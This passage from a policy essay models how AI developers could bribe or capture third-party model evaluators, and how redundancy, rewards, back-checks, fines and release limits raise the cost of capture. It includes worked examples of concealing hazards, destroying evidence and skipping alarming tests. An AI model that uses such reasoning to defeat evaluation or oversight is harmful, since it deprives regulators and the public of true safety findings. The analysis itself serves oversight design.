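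Pricing risk doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, though. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and that insurers didn't develop a way to verify their customers' security in that time. They charged for the risk but did little to reduce it. However, the essay is mostly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer could probably demand more access from a frontier developer legally required to buy a policy.

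Insurers might also compete by being lenient. Weil thinks competition would keep them accurate because an insurer that charges too little loses money when claims arrive. That is convincing for frequent claims. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a careless insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and could take business from careful rivals during that time. Its managers might have left the company before a claim arrived.

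A developer could get a lenient insurer by owning one. In a 2025 paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout opposes letting developers rely entirely on such "captive" insurers. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer backed by several frontier companies, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would have a reason to stop the others from taking risks that it would have to pay for. But all the members would benefit from lenient standards for disasters too large for the mutual to cover, so an outsider would still need to check those risks.

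## What can the designs withstand together, and is it enough for AI?

A regulator can combine designs. The table shows what each achieves alone in the running example, where a favourable report is worth $50 million to the developer and an evaluator on a flat fee will keep quiet for $4 million. The costs are based on inspections that cost $1 million each and find a hazard one time in five. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

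| Design | B* | Extra cost per evaluation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee only | 4 | 0 | An honest report doesn't put future work at risk |
| $5 million reward per hazard | 14 | 1 | Someone can verify the hazard |
| $24 million reward per hazard | 52 | 4.8 | As above, and false alarms are easy to expose |
| Wage premium of just over $230 million in all | Just over 50 | 2.3 | The evaluator expects ten years of steady work |
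| $10 million for an accurate report | 52 | About 11 | The checker recognises 90% of hazards |
| Three evaluators who can each block | 12 | 2 | All three examine the same thing |
| Two evaluators, with $11 million for exposing the other | Above 50 | 1 | They don't coordinate or miss hazards |
| Random assignment | 4, up from −32 if renewal depended on a clean report | Running the fund | Developers can't leave the fund or reject evaluators |
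| Rotation, with a successor who reads the old logs | 14.8 | Newcomers miss more hazards | The developer doesn't choose the successor |
| Back-checks on 64% of clean reports | 20 | 0.5 | Nobody knows in advance which reports |

Paying evaluators random amounts has no single threshold, and it deters only developers that deliberately cut corners, so the table omits it.

Four of the designs withstand $50 million, but their assumptions are hard to meet in AI evaluation. The cheaper designs are more practical, but each withstands much less.

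### Three evaluators, rewards and back-checks

Suppose a regulator combines three of the cheaper designs. Three evaluators can each block approval, each earns $5 million for reporting a hazard, and back-checks raise the detection probability to 50%. The developer then has to pay

3 × (5 + 0.5 × 20)/0.5 = $90 million,

which is more than the report is worth. Used separately, the three designs would add $8 million, $10 million and $16 million to the original $4 million, for a total of $38 million. They achieve more together because every extra evaluator multiplies whatever each one has to lose.

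The combination costs about $5.5 million per model: $2 million for the extra evaluations, an average of $3 million for rewards and $0.5 million for back-checks. That is slightly more than the average cost of offering a single $24 million reward, but the smaller $5 million reward gives evaluators less incentive to raise false alarms. An evaluator with $20 million to lose gains from inventing a hazard only if the chance of being caught is below 20%, compared with 55% for the $24 million reward.

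When any one of three evaluators can block a model, honest false alarms stop 14% of safe models, compared with 5% for a single evaluator. The increase costs the developer an average of $4.6 million per safe model, almost as much as everything else in the design.

The combination also needs random assignment, even though it adds nothing to the $90 million. If an honest report would end a contract worth $18 million to each evaluator, the $5 million reward becomes a net loss of $13 million. That is more than the $10 million expected loss from hiding the hazard, so all three evaluators would keep quiet without being paid to.

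Deals made before testing starts are another weakness. Each evaluator that agrees not to look properly gives up a one-in-five chance of $15 million but saves $1 million on the inspection. Buying off all three costs the developer $12 million. The developer has a one-in-five chance of needing a favour worth $50 million, so the deal is worth only $10 million to it and narrowly fails. But if the evaluators can pass off their failure as an honest mistake half the time, the price drops to $6 million and the deal goes ahead.

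### What a month's delay could cost

Anthropic's filing to sell shares gives some idea of the real stakes. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By the end of October, its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, in Chinese). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $50 million in about five and a half hours.

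Delaying a new model doesn't stop sales of the old ones, so the cost of a delay is mostly lost growth. If a new model was responsible for all of October's growth, releasing it a month later would have cost $10 billion divided by twelve, or about $830 million. If the company never made up the lost ground, that loss would recur monthly and reach $10 billion within a year. If the model was responsible for only half of the growth, and half of the revenue was profit, a month's delay would have cost about $200 million. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply, which would make a delay cheaper.

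These are rough estimates, but even the lowest is more than twice what the combined design can withstand. The table uses $1 billion as a round figure for V and shows how far each term would have to change if the others stayed the same. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Term | In the combined design | Needed to withstand $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | 3 | 34 |
| Reward for each evaluator (r) | 5 | About 157 |
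| Detection probability (p) | 50% | None: at 100%, B* is only 150 |
| Each evaluator's loss on detection (L) | 20 | About 323 |
| Developer's penalty (F) | 0 | Above 1,820 |
| Stake (V) | 1,000 | Below 90 |

Thirty-four evaluators with the power to block would stop more than four in five safe models. A reward of $157 million would make false alarms extremely profitable.

### How much an evaluator could lose

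A loss of $323 million is far beyond the means of a non-profit like METR. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists figures from METR's tax filing for 2024: revenue of $13.6 million, expenses of $8.2 million and net assets of $5.4 million. The loss would be about sixty times those assets, though METR has grown since. METR's funding also comes in large, irregular amounts. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single fundraising initiative, more than METR's revenue that year.

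A commercial evaluator would need to make about $36 million a year for its future profits to be worth $323 million. Accenture could survive a loss of that size, but the people who write its reports have much less to lose. The best-paid person listed in METR's filing earned about $244,000. A thousandth of a $1 billion stake is $1 million, which would pay that salary for four years.

Public evaluators have larger budgets. The British government plans to give AISI £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030, according to DSIT (2025), the department responsible for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million ($161 million) in October. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs on $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million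 a year to do the work the government has assigned it.

Such budgets can pay for evaluations but don't increase L, because officials who hide a hazard don't forfeit their agency's money. Applying the combined design to ten models a year, including the first evaluation of each, would cost about $65 million. That is less than AISI's planned annual budget and equals about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. Governments and developers can afford the design, but it is too weak when $1 billion is at stake.

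### A penalty on the developer

The developer has far more to lose than its evaluators. If it faces a $2 billion fine for concealment and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 billion, which cancels its whole stake. A fine slightly above $1.82 billion is enough, because the developer also has to bribe the evaluators. The fine has to be for concealing the hazard, not for the hazard itself.

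This depends heavily on back-checks. If the detection probability were 10%, bribing the three evaluators would cost only $42 million, and the fine would have to be about $9.6 billion.

Whether a regulator could collect a $2 billion fine depends on the developer's finances. For Anthropic, the fine is about nine days' revenue at October's rate, and the company told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) also reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing, the company might be unable to pay a large fine and might also be most tempted to hide bad news. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of going insolvent before anyone discovers the concealment expects to pay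 only half the fine, so the fine would have to be twice as large to deter it equally.

A regulator could require a deposit before release. If the deposit earned no interest, tying up $2 billion for a year would cost the developer about $200 million, and honest developers would pay this too. A small developer couldn't raise that much, though it would usually have a smaller stake as well. Insurance would be a poor substitute, because a developer would have less reason to fear a fine that its insurer paid. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic warns its AI systems could create liabilities that insurance may not cover.

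The law must also allow a large enough fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $81 billion, 3% would be $2.4 billion. But Franzen reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. A limit based on last year's turnover would be much too low for a company growing that fast.

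### Would a bigger fine lead to more hiding?

A bigger fine also gives the developer more reason to destroy evidence. Suppose the developer can halve the detection probability to 25% by deleting server records and keeping warnings out of writing. With no fine, this saves it $30 million in bribes, because evaluators who face less risk will accept less. With a $2 billion fine, this cuts the expected penalty to $500 million and the bribes to $60 million. Concealment, which had been unprofitable, now leaves the developer $440 million ahead, so it would spend up to that amount on destroying evidence.

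A fine of about $3.8 billion would make concealment unprofitable again at the lower detection probability, but the developer could respond by hiding more. A better approach is to make evidence harder to destroy. The developer couldn't delete sealed test logs that the regulator already holds. Whistleblowers would also help. If erasing the remaining evidence takes twenty employees, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, so the attempt would make exposure more likely.

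A developer can also avoid creating evidence by not running tests that might give alarming results. A fine for concealment doesn't apply in that case, because the developer has no results to conceal. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require those tests or let outside evaluators run them.

Honest developers may worry about paying $2 billion for a mistake. Suppose one model in five is hazardous, honest evaluators miss 30% of hazards, half of the missed hazards come to light, and a court mistakes one in ten of those cases for concealment. An honest developer's expected cost is then about $6 million per model. That is small compared with the stake, but it is a good reason to require proof that someone hid the finding.

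### Making less depend on the report

The other practical way to strengthen the design is to reduce V. A regulator that learns of the break-ins could let the developer sell the model only to vetted customers, or only without the tools the model needs to attack a network. If these limits cost the developer $80 million instead of the $1 billion a ban would cost, the combined design can withstand the stake without any fine.

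When evaluators report honestly, the limits protect the public less than a ban would. If the limits prevent 80% of the harm that a ban would, they are still better than a ban that leads the developer to corrupt the evaluators and so prevents nothing. But for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the remaining 20% may be unacceptable, and the regulator would then need a ban backed by a large fine.

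Fines work well with milder consequences. If the limits cost the developer $300 million, a fine of just over $420 million makes concealment unprofitable. The smaller stake also gives the developer less reason to destroy evidence. Halving the detection probability would be worth about $135 million to it, compared with $440 million under a ban and a $2 billion fine.

Releasing a model in stages reduces the stake less than it seems to. Suppose a first clean report lets the developer serve 5% of its users, which is worth $50 million, and later reports open up the remaining $950 million. The combined design seems safe, because $50 million is well below $90 million. But hiding the hazard at the first stage also preserves the developer's chance of reaching the later ones. If the next evaluation has a 50% chance of missing the hazard, the first clean report is worth

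50 + 0.5 × 950 = $525 million.

Staged release therefore works best if a different evaluator tests the model at each stage, with access to the earlier logs.

Splitting the consequences among evaluators doesn't help either. If each of the three harsh reports cost the developer a third of the stake, the developer could bribe the evaluators one at a time. Each bribe would cost $30 million, so it would be worthwhile whenever the stake was above $90 million.

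### Too few evaluators

Redundancy and rotation both need a large supply of evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have named six organisations between them: Accenture, Apollo, Goodfire, METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Suppose all six could do the same work, which they can't, and took yearly turns evaluating one developer. Each would return after six years, and in the original example the developer would honour a bribe of up to $26.6 million, almost seven times the $4 million needed to silence one evaluator. If they instead worked as two alternating groups of three, the developer would honour up to $40.5 million, between three and four times the $12 million needed to silence a group. A regulator short of evaluators should therefore prioritise redundancy.

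Placing evaluators inside each developer would soon run into a shortage of people. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website and names five developers it has worked with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Placing a team of six in each, as at Anthropic, would take 30 people, and having three organisations do so would take 90. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, so hiring inexperienced people would not be enough to fill the gap.

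Rotation can also save work if the successor reads the old logs. In the running example, this raises the detection probability to 37%. With three evaluators and the $5 million rewards, the threshold is then $74.4 million without any other back-checks. Without successors or back-checks, the threshold would be $42 million, which is too low even for a $50 million stake.

### Shared funders and weak checkers

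Random assignment gives little protection if every evaluator in the pool depends on the same donor. Suppose each of three evaluators receives a grant worth $27 million to it over the long run. If they think a harsh report has a 56% chance of ending that grant, the expected loss from reporting a hazard is about $15 million. That cancels the $15 million each would lose by hiding it, so all three keep quiet without a bribe. If only one of them depended on that donor, bribing the other two would still cost $60 million, enough to withstand the original stake.

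Some research groups rely heavily on one donor or one type of funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of nearly $12 million from the same donor over the previous year and a half. METR has many donors, but contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue in 2024. A regulator could ask evaluators to disclose their largest donors, then make sure the three it assigns to a model don't all depend on the same one.

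The checker can also be too close to the evaluator. AISI is one of METR's donors, so if it re-examined a METR report, finding a hidden hazard would embarrass them both. The British government could avoid this by having one body award the grants and another carry out the checks.

Governments may also depend on developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to a new public biosecurity laboratory. That is more than the extra money for AISI. The gift doesn't compromise AISI's tests, because the laboratory is separate and does different work, but ministers may be less willing to punish companies that support one of their main projects.

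In the United States, CAISI would be the obvious body to carry out back-checks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Its staff are reporting to the White House, and this has raised concerns about its independence. A developer with influence over the White House might be able to weaken a back-check without approaching the checkers.

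### A simulation of evaluator capture

The formula for the capture threshold leaves out how customers, investors and rival developers react. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that includes these reactions. Six invented AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. An evaluator publishes test scores, and a regulator and several kinds of funder respond. In one version, fixed rules determine everyone's decisions. In the other, language models decide for the companies, the regulator and the funders.

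In a simulation in an appendix, the evaluator becomes a business that depends on the companies it tests. Companies that pay can submit several variants of a model each round, keep the best score, and get early information about how new tests will be scored. The evaluator doesn't suppress findings, so the simulation is closer to the dispute over Chatbot Arena than to a bribe, and it can't test the $90 million threshold.

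The main outcome is market concentration, measured on a scale where 1 means one company has all the customers. In thirty rule-based runs, capture raised concentration by 0.041 on average. A difference that large would appear about one time in five even if capture had no effect. In the two runs with language models, concentration fell by 0.019 and 0.039. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01 in both.

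Dave and colleagues say that neither effect on concentration is established, and two runs could hardly establish one. If capture made no difference, both runs would still show a fall a quarter of the time. Concentration also varies a lot for other reasons. It ended at 0.29, 0.41 and 0.53 in three ordinary runs with the same language model but different random events. A standard 95% confidence interval for the two capture runs goes from a fall of about 0.16 to a rise of about 0.10. That range includes the average from the rule-based runs, so the language-model and rule-based versions may not disagree.
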